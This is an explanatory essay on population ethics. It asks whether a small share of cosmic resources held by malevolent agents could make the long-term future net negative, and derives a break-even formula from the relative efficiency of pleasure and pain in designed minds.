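# Could a small malevolent share of cosmic resources outweigh a benign majority's share?

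## The question and the terms it uses

Writers on the long-term future often imagine a civilisation that spreads from Earth to other stars and galaxies and divides their matter and energy among many holders with different aims. Suppose 99% of those resources go to agents who use them well, and 1% go to agents who use them to make others suffer. Is such a future good on balance, meaning that it contains more value than disvalue?

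If benign holders have 99% of cosmic resources and malevolent holders have 1%, whether the good outweighs the harm depends on how much good or harm each side produces per unit of resources. If a galaxy in malevolent hands does ten times as much harm as a galaxy in benign hands does good, the good exceeds the harm by 99 to 10. At a hundred times as much, the harm exceeds the good by 100 to 99. The factor might be that large if intense pain takes fewer resources to produce than intense pleasure, or if suffering counts for more than happiness of the same size. It might also be that large if benign holders use most of their galaxies for things that yield little happiness, while malevolent holders use theirs only for cruelty. But the factor could fall below one if malevolent holders are wasteful or busy with other things.

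Benign and malevolent owners could end up dividing the universe's resources without a war. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect the first periods of space settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. If people divided these equally among everyone then alive, some would go to owners with harmful aims. The malevolent share is the fraction of all usable resources held by agents who want suffering for its own sake. The benign share is the fraction held by agents who do more good than harm with it. The two shares need not add up to 100%, since some holders may fit neither description.

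### The scale of the resources

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many human lives the energy of nearby stars could support. He took 10¹³ stars for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that very advanced technology could extract enough energy from each star for 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. These figures give 10³⁸ simulated minds running at once, so each century of delay before settlement would lose roughly 10³⁸ potential lives. His more cautious estimate, which excludes simulated people, was about 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star, or 10²³ in the supercluster. The inputs are rough, but Bostrom's argument relies on the results being very large, which is true of both estimates.

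The supercluster is a small part of what lies within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach or influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. The expansion of space puts everything farther away out of range. A malevolent share of 1% would be 200 million galaxies.

Present life uses almost none of this. Shulman (2012) notes that the Sun's energy output is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater than the energy that goes into all life on Earth, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a short blog post that supplied much of the vocabulary for the question. Animal nervous systems use only part of the energy that goes into life.

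If value grows in proportion to resources, the size of the universe doesn't affect the answer to the 99-to-1 puzzle, because doubling the number of galaxies doubles both the good and the bad. But the universe's size does make the happiness and suffering on Earth today too small to affect the total, so knowing whether life now is good or bad on balance helps little in judging whether the future will be.

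Bostrom's argument also assumes that the lives in question would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide the minimal conditions for a worthwhile life. That reason concerns only what the civilisation could do, and a holder who wants others to suffer would use the same ability to cause suffering.

### Pleasure, pain and the unit of account

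Adding up good and bad requires a theory of what to count. Hedonism is the view that a being's wellbeing depends only on its positive and negative conscious experiences. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that evaluates populations of different sizes. One position in it, the total view, holds that a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing. Total hedonistic utilitarianism combines hedonism with the total view, so the value of an outcome is all the pleasure in it minus all the pain, no matter who feels them or when. Shulman addresses his post to people who hold a view of this kind.

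A unit of pleasure, or hedon, is a fixed amount of pleasant experience, so a longer or more intense pleasure contains more units. Shulman measures the output of matter in "hedons per joule" and, for pain, "dolors per joule". No instrument measures either quantity, and he concedes that measuring them involves definitions and value judgements. He proposes basing the units on evidence such as the choices agents make between pains and pleasures, and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, that an experience involves.

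Some people build a moral judgement into the unit, so that one unit of pain is by definition whatever one unit of pleasure makes up for. Shulman prefers to separate the size of an experience from the weight that a moral view gives it. This makes it easier to check whether an estimate counts badness twice, as it does if an author assigns agony a very large number of units because it is so bad and then multiplies by an extra moral weight for the same reason. This mistake is easy to make with data on choices, because a person who refuses to accept a minute of agony in return for an hour of bliss may think the agony is larger than the bliss, or equally large but morally weightier.

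### Hedonium and dolorium

Hedonium is computing matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Dolorium is the counterpart for pain. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing the term "hedonium". It also records "utilitronium", which some writers use more broadly for matter optimised for whatever has ultimate value. H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Shulman expects by default that H equals D, but others dispute this.

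He thinks these two materials would dominate a hedonistic total because they could produce far more pleasure or pain per joule than biological life. Biological life generates both at a very low density, since only a tiny fraction of the available energy reaches a nervous system. Very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems, which are detailed software copies, using much less energy than the originals need. These emulations would still include brain functions other than feeling, such as controlling muscles or digestion. Designers who cared only about pleasure or only about pain could increase the yield per joule further by keeping only the features that matter for the experience and raising its intensity to the maximum. If a civilisation then spent even a modest fraction of a galaxy on hedonium or dolorium, human and animal life, on Earth and on any planets that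 settlers had made habitable, would contribute negligibly to the total. Shulman also expects computing matter built for other purposes to fall short of hedonium and dolorium by orders of magnitude.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar view from a more general starting point. They argue that value per unit of resources probably follows a fat-tailed distribution across different uses, as personal wealth does across people, so the very best uses would yield far more than almost any others. Their examples, which also include the size of cities, come from the present world, so they make the claim somewhat plausible but don't show how large the gap would be among minds designed from scratch.

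The dominance argument depends on digital minds being able to feel, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes as a philosophically controversial position. If only biological creatures can feel, Bostrom's 10²³ humans are a better guide to the stakes than his 10³⁸, and the gap between an optimised use of resources and an ordinary one is much smaller. The argument also depends on someone making hedonium or dolorium in quantity. A commenter under Shulman's post objected that open competition among space-faring cultures would favour those that put their resources into reproduction, so both materials might stay rare. This objection doesn't refute Shulman's conditional claim that if a nontrivial amount of either exists, it outweighs everything else.

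A reader who rejects hedonism has reason to mark down the value of hedonium, but much less reason to mark down the disvalue of dolorium. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" in constant bliss but without autonomy or growth. A hedonist could regard this future as close to ideal, but it might lose almost everything of value on an objective list theory, which counts knowledge, friendship and beauty as parts of wellbeing in their own right. Dolorium divides opinion less because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out, severe suffering is worth preventing on most moral views, even those that differ about what is good.

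### Deliberate and incidental suffering

Suffering on a cosmic scale could come about without anyone wanting it. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts risks of astronomical future suffering, or "s-risks", by their causes. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Baumann's present-day example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable. Future versions might include research on sentient simulations, or digital workers whose learning depends on painful signals. Agential suffering is suffering that an agent causes on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for retribution. Natural suffering, such as that of wild animals, occurs with no powerful agent involved.

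The malevolent share concerns only agential suffering that the agent wants for its own sake. A simple test is whether the agent would accept the same result without the suffering if it took no extra money or effort. A factory farm owner would accept, or at least would not mind. A sadist would refuse, because he wants the suffering itself.

Whether punishment is malevolent in this sense depends on its motive. A ruler who inflicts pain only to deter others would accept a painless deterrent that worked as well, whereas a ruler who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would not. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, many people feel that those who break fundamental norms deserve suffering beyond what rehabilitation or deterrence requires. Malevolence therefore includes people who believe they are doing justice, even if they do not have a cruel temperament.

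Threats are a borderline case. In an escalating conflict, one side might threaten to create vast suffering to make the other side yield, and might carry out the threat if it failed. The act would be intentional, and Baumann counts it as agential. But the side making the threat would prefer its opponent to give in, and perhaps no one in the conflict values suffering for its own sake. Resources used for such threats have to be considered separately, because the amount of suffering depends on how the bargaining goes as well as on how much each side holds.

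The distinction matters for the arithmetic because the amount of suffering per joule depends on the holder's purpose. A holder who wants suffering has a reason to make as much of it as each joule allows, which in the limit means dolorium. Where suffering is a by-product, the main purpose sets its amount, and engineers may reduce it when doing so takes few resources. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers that fanatical movements pose to the far future, argues that growing technological control will make outcomes depend more on what powerful agents want and less on accident, so that intentional harm plausibly becomes the main source of future harm. The essay cites the fall in deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800, which supports the claim about accidents better than the claim about intentions. The calculation must still subtract the incidental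 suffering that benign holders cause from the good they do, and a holder who causes more suffering than good no longer belongs to the benign share.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Authors make three different claims about bad futures: that a future can contain astronomical suffering, that it can lose most of its potential value, and that it can be net negative. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

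Astronomical suffering is measured by its absolute amount, regardless of how much happiness exists elsewhere. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, adopts a definition that requires the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. He notes that a future with many fortunate lives can still qualify.

Lost potential is the gap between what happens and the best that could have happened. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great". Their example of a pleasant future that may fall far short has a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free, in a civilisation that remains small on the cosmic scale. On a view with no upper limit on value, they give it an illustrative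 score of 0.0001. On that score, it would lose nearly all potential value but still be better than extinction. "Astronomical waste" is a related term whose meaning has shifted. Bostrom's title referred to the value lost through delay, whereas later authors, according to EA Forum's *astronomical waste*, typically mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong.

A net negative future is one whose total value is below zero, so that an empty future would have been better. Of the three outcomes, only this one requires weighing the suffering against the happiness.

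The table below applies the three tests to some simple futures, assuming that H equals D, that pleasure and pain of equal size count equally, and that value grows in proportion to resources.

| Future | Astronomical suffering | Most potential value lost | Net negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentient life at all | No | Yes | No (exactly zero) |
| A hundred billion happy people in one solar system | No | Yes | No |
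| A small, miserable population on one planet | No | Yes | Yes |
| 99% of resources as hedonium, 1% as dolorium | Yes | No | No |
| 99% of resources for ordinary happy lives, 1% as dolorium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have the same 99-to-1 split. If the benign share is used for hedonium, the total is 98% of what hedonium everywhere would yield. If it is used for ordinary happy lives instead, the total is negative when those lives produce less than a ninety-ninth of what hedonium would produce from the same resources. Shulman's argument implies that they would produce far less than that.

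The difference between the columns matters when reading warnings about small hostile minorities. When *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that fanatics in control of 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering, the claim concerns the first column and does not settle the third. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* says explicitly that the upsides of space settlement may or may not counterbalance the suffering, depending in part on how much one values creating happy beings. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all. If he is right, nothing benign holders do with their 99% can offset any suffering, and the future is net negative however small the malevolent share is.

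## How to calculate the break-even share

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman approximates the net pleasure in a settled galaxy as the expected amount of hedonium times H, minus the expected amount of dolorium times D. If H equals D, the result is positive whenever there is more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman concludes that "even quite weak benevolence" could be enough.

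His approximation uses amounts of the two materials, whereas the 99-to-1 puzzle uses shares of resources. Suppose benign holders own 99% of resources but put only 1% of their holdings into hedonium, while malevolent holders put all of their 1% into dolorium. Hedonium then takes up 0.99% of all resources and dolorium 1%, so the total is slightly below zero if nothing else contributes.

The formula below extends Shulman's approximation to start from shares. It is new to this report, and the numbers in the examples are only illustrative.

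### From amounts to shares

Call the total usable energy E. Benign holders have b × E of it and malevolent holders have m × E. If each side turned everything it had into its preferred material, benign holders would produce b × E × H units of pleasure and malevolent holders m × E × D units of pain.

Neither side is likely to do that, so each term needs a use efficiency. Benign holders who get a thousandth as much happiness out of a joule as hedonium would have a u_b of 0.001. Malevolent holders who spend a tenth of their energy on dolorium, and the rest on things that involve no feeling, have a u_m of 0.1. The pain term also needs the moral weight w, the number of units of pleasure that make up for one unit of pain. Total value is then:

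E × (b × u_b × H − m × u_m × D × w)

Dividing by E × u_b × H doesn't change whether the result is above or below zero, provided that u_b is greater than zero. It leaves:

b − r × m, where r = (D/H) × w × (u_m/u_b)

The harm ratio r is the disvalue of one unit of resources in malevolent hands divided by the value of one unit in benign hands. A future in which benign holders own everything and use it as they actually would has a value of 1. If benign holders own 99%, malevolent holders own 1%, and r is 10, the total value is 0.99 − (0.01 × 10) = 0.89.

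Subtracting one term from the other assumes that each parcel of resources adds to or takes from the total independently of the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this separability, and point out that, at large scales, only views on which value grows linearly with resources have it.

### What belongs in each input

Benign holders also cause some incidental suffering, which must be subtracted from the happiness they produce to get u_b. Suppose they produce happiness at 0.01 of the hedonium rate and suffering at 0.002 of the dolorium rate, with D equal to H. If suffering and happiness count equally, u_b is 0.008. If suffering counts three times as much, u_b falls to 0.004. With a u_m of 0.1, tripling w then raises r sixfold, from 12.5 to 75. An estimate of the break-even share that applies the extra weight only to deliberate cruelty will therefore be too high. Any happiness in malevolent territory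 must likewise be subtracted from u_m.

In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) compares H and D to miles per hour, since both are rates. He notes that they leave out the resources needed to create the hardware and software, and that hardware for pain might take fewer resources or be easier to create than hardware for pleasure, even if H equals D. The use efficiencies in the formula should account for these resources. A holder who uses half of his energy on design and construction can't have a use efficiency above 0.5.

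Knutsson also asks whether "optimised" hardware means the best that physics allows or the best that someone is likely to build. Either standard works if the estimate uses it throughout, because the answer depends only on the products u_b × H and u_m × D, and a higher u_b offsets a lower standard for H. But if an author takes H from the physical limit and then sets u_b by how far people fall short of realistic technology, the estimate omits the gap between realistic technology and the physical limit, and so overstates how productive the benign side is.

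The ratio D/H and the weight w also affect r only through their product. Multiplying the suffering that a unit of resources can produce by ten has the same effect on r as multiplying the weight of suffering by ten. Shulman proposed to distinguish traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trades they would accept between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that two people who accept different trades might disagree about morality or about engineering, and the trades wouldn't show which. A value of r on its own has the same problem. Research on how minds produce pain could change an estimate of D/H but wouldn't directly change w, so a useful estimate gives D/H and w separately.

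### Solving for the break-even share

Total value is zero when b = r × m. If the two sides hold everything between them, b is 1 − m, and solving for m gives:

m* = 1/(1 + r)

If some resources lie idle, or go to holders who create neither value nor disvalue, b is no longer 1 − m. For a given benign share the threshold is then:

m* = b/r

| Harm ratio (r) | m* if the two sides hold everything | m* if benign holders have 10% and other holdings are neutral |
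|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The break-even shares in the right-hand column are lower only because so many of the resources are idle. At break-even, malevolent holders have the same fraction of the resources in use in both columns. They can't make the total negative if b/r is more than the share benign holders leave over. For example, if benign holders have 60% and r is 1, malevolent holders would need 60% to break even, but only 40% is left.

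When r is high, the threshold is close to 1/r, so doubling r roughly halves it. When r is low, doubling it lowers the threshold proportionally less. For example, raising r from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%. If r is 0.1, malevolent holders need 91% of all resources to break even.

To check someone else's claim, a reader can solve the formula for r. A malevolent share of m makes the future net negative only if r is greater than (1 − m)/m. That means r has to exceed 99 for a share of 1%, and roughly a million for a share of one in a million.

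A malevolent minority could cause astronomical suffering with few resources and still be outweighed by a benign majority. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that advanced AI could let fanatics inflict extreme suffering on their enemies "at relatively small cost". Suppose fanatics with 1% of the affectable universe's 20 billion galaxies use 0.01% of their energy to make dolorium, and nothing else they do matters morally. They would be using the energy of 20,000 galaxies to cause suffering, but their u_m would be only 0.0001. If u_b is 0.1, and pain and pleasure take equal energy to produce and carry equal weight, r is 0.001 and the fanatics would need 99.9% of all resources to make the future net negative. The "small cost" raises r if it means that each joule produces more suffering, but not if it means that fanatics use few joules for this purpose.

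### Two worked cases

The two cases below have opposite sources of imbalance. In both, the two sides hold everything.

| Case | D/H | w | u_m | u_b | r | m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless majority | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.99% |
| Wasteful minority | 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | 25% |

In the first case, pain takes as many resources to produce as pleasure and carries no more moral weight. Malevolent holders produce a tenth of the maximum possible suffering with their resources. Benign holders produce only a thousandth of the maximum possible happiness with theirs, perhaps because they fill their galaxies with pleasant but ordinary lives, or with monuments. If using all resources for hedonium would produce 1 unit of happiness, a 99-to-1 split produces 0.00099 units of happiness and 0.001 units of suffering, so a malevolent share of 1% is just enough to make the future net negative.

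The second case has every asymmetry a pessimist might expect between happiness and suffering. Suffering takes a tenth as much energy to produce as happiness and counts three times as much, so a joule of dolorium does thirty times as much harm as a joule of hedonium does good. The break-even share is still 25%, since benign holders now use their resources ten times as efficiently as malevolent ones. With the same 99-to-1 split, the happiness adds 0.099 and the suffering subtracts 0.003.

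Careless use of resources by benign holders lowers the threshold as much as reducing the resources needed to produce suffering by the same factor. Cutting u_b to a tenth multiplies r by ten, and so does producing dolorium with a tenth of the resources. Someone who concludes that H equals D has therefore settled only one of the inputs, and can still arrive at a threshold of 1% or far below.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, makes a similar point: a future could lose most of its value if groups spend even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats against each other. It gives three reasons. Bads may count for more than goods, goods may have an upper limit while bads have none, and some bads may take far fewer resources to create. The first reason corresponds to w and the third to D/H, and the arithmetic is the same whether the resources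 go to threats or to sadism. The essay's list doesn't include low u_b, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that the best uses of resources yield far more than almost all others makes a low u_b plausible, even among people who mean well.

It takes a smaller malevolent share to lose most of the future's value than to make the future net negative. If the benign and malevolent sides together hold all resources, the future is worth half as much as an all-benign one when m = 1/(2 × (1 + r)), which is half the break-even share. When r is 100, this is about 0.5%. In the first case, though, the careless majority alone loses 99.9% of the value of the best possible future. The malevolent 1% lowers the total only from 0.001 of that value to just under zero.

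Careless use of resources and suffering that takes few resources to produce affect the sign of the total in the same way, but not its size. Suppose the split is 99 to 1, u_m is 0.1, u_b is 0.01, and pain and pleasure take equal resources to produce and have equal weight, so r is 10. If u_b falls to 0.001, the total is −0.00001. If suffering instead takes a tenth of the resources to produce, the total is −0.0001. Both changes raise r to 100, but the second leaves ten times as much happiness and ten times as much suffering as the first, which matters to anyone who averages over several possible futures.

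### Where the formula fails

If u_b is zero, r is undefined, and if u_b is negative, the formula gives a meaningless share. For example, an r of −2 gives a break-even share of −100%. u_b could be negative even if the majority has good intentions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains made in human wellbeing. They also mention critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. On such a view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value.

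Well-meaning holders who do more harm than good need a separate term. If they hold a share c, and each unit of their resources does k times as much harm as a benign unit does good, the break-even share is (b − k × c)/r. With 60% in benign hands, 30% in well-meaning but harmful hands and an r of 100, the break-even share is 0.3% if k is 1. It is zero if k is 2, because the accidental harm alone then cancels all the good.

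The formula fails in a different way on lexical views, which hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Neither w nor r then has a finite value for that suffering, and any amount of it makes the future net negative, whatever the benign side does. Less absolute views can also be a problem, because the formula applies the same w to all pain, however intense. D measures a total, and as Knutsson observes, it is an open question whether hardware that maximises a total would concentrate it in a few intense experiences or spread it over many milder ones. If intense pain counts for more per unit, r depends on which arrangement malevolent holders choose, and the most harmful choice may not be dolorium as Shulman defined it.

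Value might also not be a simple sum. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes a capped form of utilitarianism, V = f(total wellbeing), where f always rises with wellbeing but never passes an upper limit. If f(0) = 0, this cap doesn't change the break-even share, because V has the same sign as total wellbeing. The break-even share can change a lot under a view that caps good and bad separately, or one that values variety, on which the billionth galaxy of identical hedonium may be worth less than the first.

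Knutsson has a more basic doubt about this calculation. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and points out that no one can answer without knowing what a unit of each would be. Pleasure and pain may have the same problem. One proposal in philosophy is to use the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit, but he finds it unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for purpose-built hardware. If he is right, D/H has no value to estimate. We might still ask how many joules of hedonium would make up for one joule of dolorium, which would give (D/H) × w in a single judgement. This requires no unit of experience, but it combines the moral and engineering questions, which Knutsson recommends keeping separate. Anyone who thinks happiness and suffering can't be compared at all will also reject it.

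Finally, the formula describes one completed future and doesn't predict how its inputs affect each other. A commenter under Shulman's post argued that large amounts of hedonium and dolorium are likely to occur together, because a powerful faction that cares about pleasure gives its rivals a reason to threaten torture. Another commenter asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carries out a threat. In that case b would fall without any increase in suffering, and the shares at the start of space settlement would be a poor guide to the final shares used in the formula.

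## Whether suffering costs less to produce than happiness in designed minds

If the two sides hold all resources and every other input is equal, raising D/H from 1 to 100 lowers the break-even share from 50% to just below 1%. Nobody has built hedonium or dolorium, so any estimate of D/H depends on arguments about what feelings are and what a mind needs to have them.

### Shulman's case for equal yields

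In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman expects happiness and suffering to be equally energy-efficient "by symmetry". To the extent that pain involves conscious reflection, memory and decision-making, pleasure does too, so the supporting machinery should need about the same energy for both. The remaining difference is whether the feeling is good or bad, and there is no obvious reason why either should take more energy.

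Shulman sets aside the fact that animals often seem to feel pain more strongly than pleasure. Evolution shaped both feelings to help animals survive and reproduce, and an animal loses more offspring to a fatal injury than it gains from a single mating. A designer of hedonium doesn't have this constraint and can set pleasure to its maximum.

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compared ten components of suffering, from detecting a stimulus to planning, with their counterparts in happiness. Most are mirror images. For example, suffering makes an animal less inclined to repeat an action and happiness makes it more inclined, and a sufferer thinks about how to end the experience while a happy person thinks about how to prolong it. Hormones and other bodily changes don't reverse so neatly, but they are probably not the main thing that makes suffering bad. Tomasik concludes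 that the two processes are fairly symmetric in principle. His view carries some weight because it isn't the convenient one for someone who, like him, gives extreme suffering moral priority over happiness.

Pleasure and pain may use different amounts of energy even if they rely on matching components, and turning one into the other by reversing a sign requires a zero point. Tomasik argues that the choice of zero is arbitrary in a simple program that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, the program's greatest pleasure and greatest pain are the same size. If 0.9 is neutral, the greatest pleasure is 0.1 and the greatest pain is 0.9, so D/H is 9, assuming that every reward takes the same energy to process. If 1 is neutral, the program can suffer but can't enjoy anything.

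Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* questions the starting presumption, asking what justifies the words "by symmetry". A defender could appeal to ignorance: if we don't know how matter produces feelings, we have no reason to expect an error in one direction more than the other. That would make a ratio of 1 a sensible middle estimate, but it wouldn't show that the true ratio is close to 1, since ratios of 10 and 0.1 would be equally likely. According to the essay, philosophers have defended views ranging roughly from symmetry to a strong asymmetry on the side of suffering. If so, someone who gives each view some credence should have a middle estimate above 1.

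### The entropy objection

In a comment on Shulman's post, Gwern asked why anyone would expect symmetry between pain and pleasure. Gwern argued that far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states might also outnumber pleasant ones. Gwern added that stimulating peripheral nerves easily causes horrific pain, whereas pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replied that the post had already dealt with arguments from evolution, and Gwern answered that the point was about thermodynamics.

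Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit a given description, so disordered states have high entropy. Keeping something orderly uses up negentropy, roughly the usable order that concentrated energy provides. Gwern argued that if pleasure is a low-entropy state and pain a high-entropy one, pleasure will always take more negentropy to create and maintain than pain.

Shulman accepted that a healthy body has lower entropy than a failing one. But he argued that pain is linked to disorder because animals evolved to feel pain when their bodies malfunction, and he saw no need for a designer to copy that link. A designer also need not copy how animals' nerves are wired. An animal can detect damage from heat or pressure at a single spot, so pain could evolve to be wired directly to nerves there. Good things are harder to identify, and their connection to pleasure is less direct.

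This reply seems right about the energy needed to run a mind. The entropy of a body is different from the entropy of the process that produces a feeling. Brains in agony and brains in bliss are both intricate working systems, while something as disordered as a hot gas feels neither. In a computer, storing a minus sign takes as much energy as storing a plus sign. Gwern's conclusion would follow if the computations behind pain were more disordered than those behind pleasure, but the comments contain no evidence that they are.

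A later version of the argument concerns minds in general, so Shulman's reply about evolved bodies doesn't answer it. A commenter made it under *A review of what affective neuroscience knows about suffering & valence*, an essay on research into what makes experiences feel good or bad (their valence). The commenter expects bad states to outnumber good ones among randomly configured conscious systems, so random disturbances would rarely make things better. This is a guess, since no one has surveyed such systems.

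Even if pleasant configurations are rarer than unpleasant ones, this matters more for inventing hedonium than for running it, because a designer who finds one pleasant configuration can copy it. Rarity would increase the energy needed to run hedonium if random faults kept knocking it out of its pleasant state and the hardware had to correct them. If these corrections took as much energy as the experience itself, and dolorium needed none, hedonium would take twice as much energy as dolorium, so D/H would be 2.

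### Minds that need the world to go well

Gwern's last comment asked whether the discussion was about minds isolated from the outside universe or minds connected to it. If an artificial mind cared about the state of the universe and had true information about it, satisfying that mind would take as much negentropy as arranging the universe to suit it. For any preferences that we would care about, Gwern wrote, this means an orderly universe. Shulman did not answer in the thread.

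His earlier reply doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a designer is free to attach pleasure to any state. A designer who makes a mind's satisfaction depend on the facts has given up that freedom. Hedonists can still set the objection aside, because hedonium is isolated in Gwern's sense and its pleasure stays at maximum whatever happens outside it.

If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, it is harder to produce with few resources. Creating minds that are easy to please could reduce the resources needed. Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, imagines creating lots of people who crave green cubes and then giving them green cubes. Supplying the cubes takes little energy, but Chi finds it bizarre to call this outcome ideal. If the preferences worth satisfying are for peace, love or discovery, satisfying them requires maintaining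 a world in which these exist, whereas frustrating them does not.

Each satisfied mind requires less extra energy when many minds share the same flourishing world. Suppose that maintaining the world takes as much energy as running 1,000 minds. With ten inhabitants, each satisfied mind takes 101 times as much energy as an isolated one. With a million inhabitants, it takes only 1.001 times as much. Gwern's objection is therefore strongest against futures in which each mind needs its own world.

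### What a unit of pleasure could be

Knutsson (2017) compares pleasure and pain to fear and pride, and doubts that pleasure and pain come in quantities that anyone could add, subtract or compare per joule, even with better instruments. He adds that even if some definition of a hedon made H equal to D, the pleasure and pain measured that way might not be the kinds that matter morally.

A defender of H = D can find a partial answer in Moen (2012), *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, which argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in volume. In the paper's example, a person enjoys the first four slices of bread, feels neutral about the next two, and finds any more than that painful. Fear and pride aren't opposite sides of one dimension, because reducing fear doesn't eventually turn it into pride.

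Moen rejects two other accounts, each of which would lead to a different kind of hedonium:

- Response theory defines a pleasure as an experience that its subject wants to continue. The engineering question would then be whether a strong wish to continue takes as much energy as a strong wish to stop. Moen objects that the theory gets things backwards, because people want pancakes for their pleasant taste.
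- Split experience theory, which he attributes to Jeremy Bentham, treats pleasure as a separate reading on an inner meter. Designers could then run the meter alone and leave out everything else.

On Moen's account, pleasantness always belongs to some particular experience, so hedonium would also have to produce an experience such as a taste, a sound or a thought. He isn't certain that the feeling of being burned could ever be pleasant. If the experiences that take the least energy could only be painful, D would be greater than H.

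Even if pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension, it may extend further in one direction than the other. Temperature, for example, has a lowest point but no comparable highest point. Moen argues that we can rank pleasures and pains on one scale, which answers part of Knutsson's doubt but doesn't settle the ratio.

Just-noticeable differences might serve as units on this scale. Knutsson can imagine an experiment in which people report such differences in moderate pleasure or pain. But if engineers built a machine to register as many of these differences as possible, it might count as suffering more than any human without seeming to suffer severely. Knutsson expects some people to feel that such a machine had cheated.

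A defender could compare experiences by trades instead of steps. A pleasure and a suffering would be equal and opposite if a mind that knew both well would be only just willing to undergo the suffering to get the pleasure. Tomasik thinks it plausible that someone could build a mind willing to endure torture for an immense pleasure. But he warns that the mind's choices and reports must reflect what happens inside it, since a programmer can make any computer print that an experience was worth being tortured for. Even a brain's choices can be a poor guide to what it enjoys because, according to the review of affective neuroscience, separate systems support wanting and liking. A designed mind might likewise endure great suffering for something it hardly enjoys.

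Shulman also thought that agents' choices and neuron counts support the symmetry. Knutsson asks which amounts of pleasure and pain we are supposed to treat as equal when we count neurons, and how existing data on choices would support H = D. The second question is awkward for Shulman because the data came from evolved creatures, and he had argued that evolution's distribution of pain and pleasure is irrelevant to hedonium.

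One argument for H = D needs no unit. It starts with the most efficient dolorium that physics allows and assumes that an engineer could build its mirror image, which runs the same computations with the valence reversed. The mirror image would use the same energy and feel as good as the original feels bad, on any measure that treats the two directions alike, so H is at least as large as D. The same reasoning starting from hedonium shows that D is at least as large as H, so the two are equal. The weak point is the assumption that every mind has a mirror image.

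Some research on language models bears indirectly on this assumption. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who estimated the "experienced utility" of such models. They located a zero point that separates positive from negative values, and stayed neutral on whether the models have conscious experiences. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that models process negative valence at an earlier stage than positive valence, and suggests that the two are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis. It also offers a simpler explanation, that words like "rejected" and "failed" are easier to recognise without context. Mirror-image minds would be more plausible if valence lay on a single axis than if it involved separate processes, but these results concern functional states that may involve no feeling.

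### The cost of designing the hardware

Knutsson suggests that hardware for pain might be easier to create than hardware for pleasure, which is plausible if the designer starts from an animal brain. In *Hedonic asymmetries*, Christiano (2020) compares evolution to an engineer who trains an agent with rewards. If the engineer penalises a harmless action by mistake, the agent avoids it and loses little, but if the engineer rewards a useless action by mistake, the agent repeats it again and again. Evolution therefore had to close off every easy source of pleasure that animals found, using general defences such as boredom. It faced no comparable pressure to protect animals against unusual ways of causing suffering.

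Someone tampering with a copied brain would have to overcome those defences to make it lastingly happy, but not to make it suffer. This is consistent with the review's finding that researchers can cause pain easily but find pleasure much harder to generate on demand, even though they have trouble locating pain in the brain and pleasure has a clearer location.

Christiano allows that evolution might have produced defences that apply to every possible mind, in which case no outcome could be as good as the worst outcomes are bad. He thinks this is unlikely because the defences only needed to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes, and future engineers will be much better at finding them.

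A defender of H = D can also reply that designers need to invent hedonium only once. Even if inventing it used up the energy of an entire galaxy, benign holders with 99% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would lose about one part in 20 billion of their holdings. Each new piece of hardware also takes energy to build, but the longer the hardware lasts, the smaller construction's share of the total energy. If building it takes as much energy as running it for 1,000 years, construction uses half of the total when the hardware lasts 1,000 years and 0.1% when it lasts a million.

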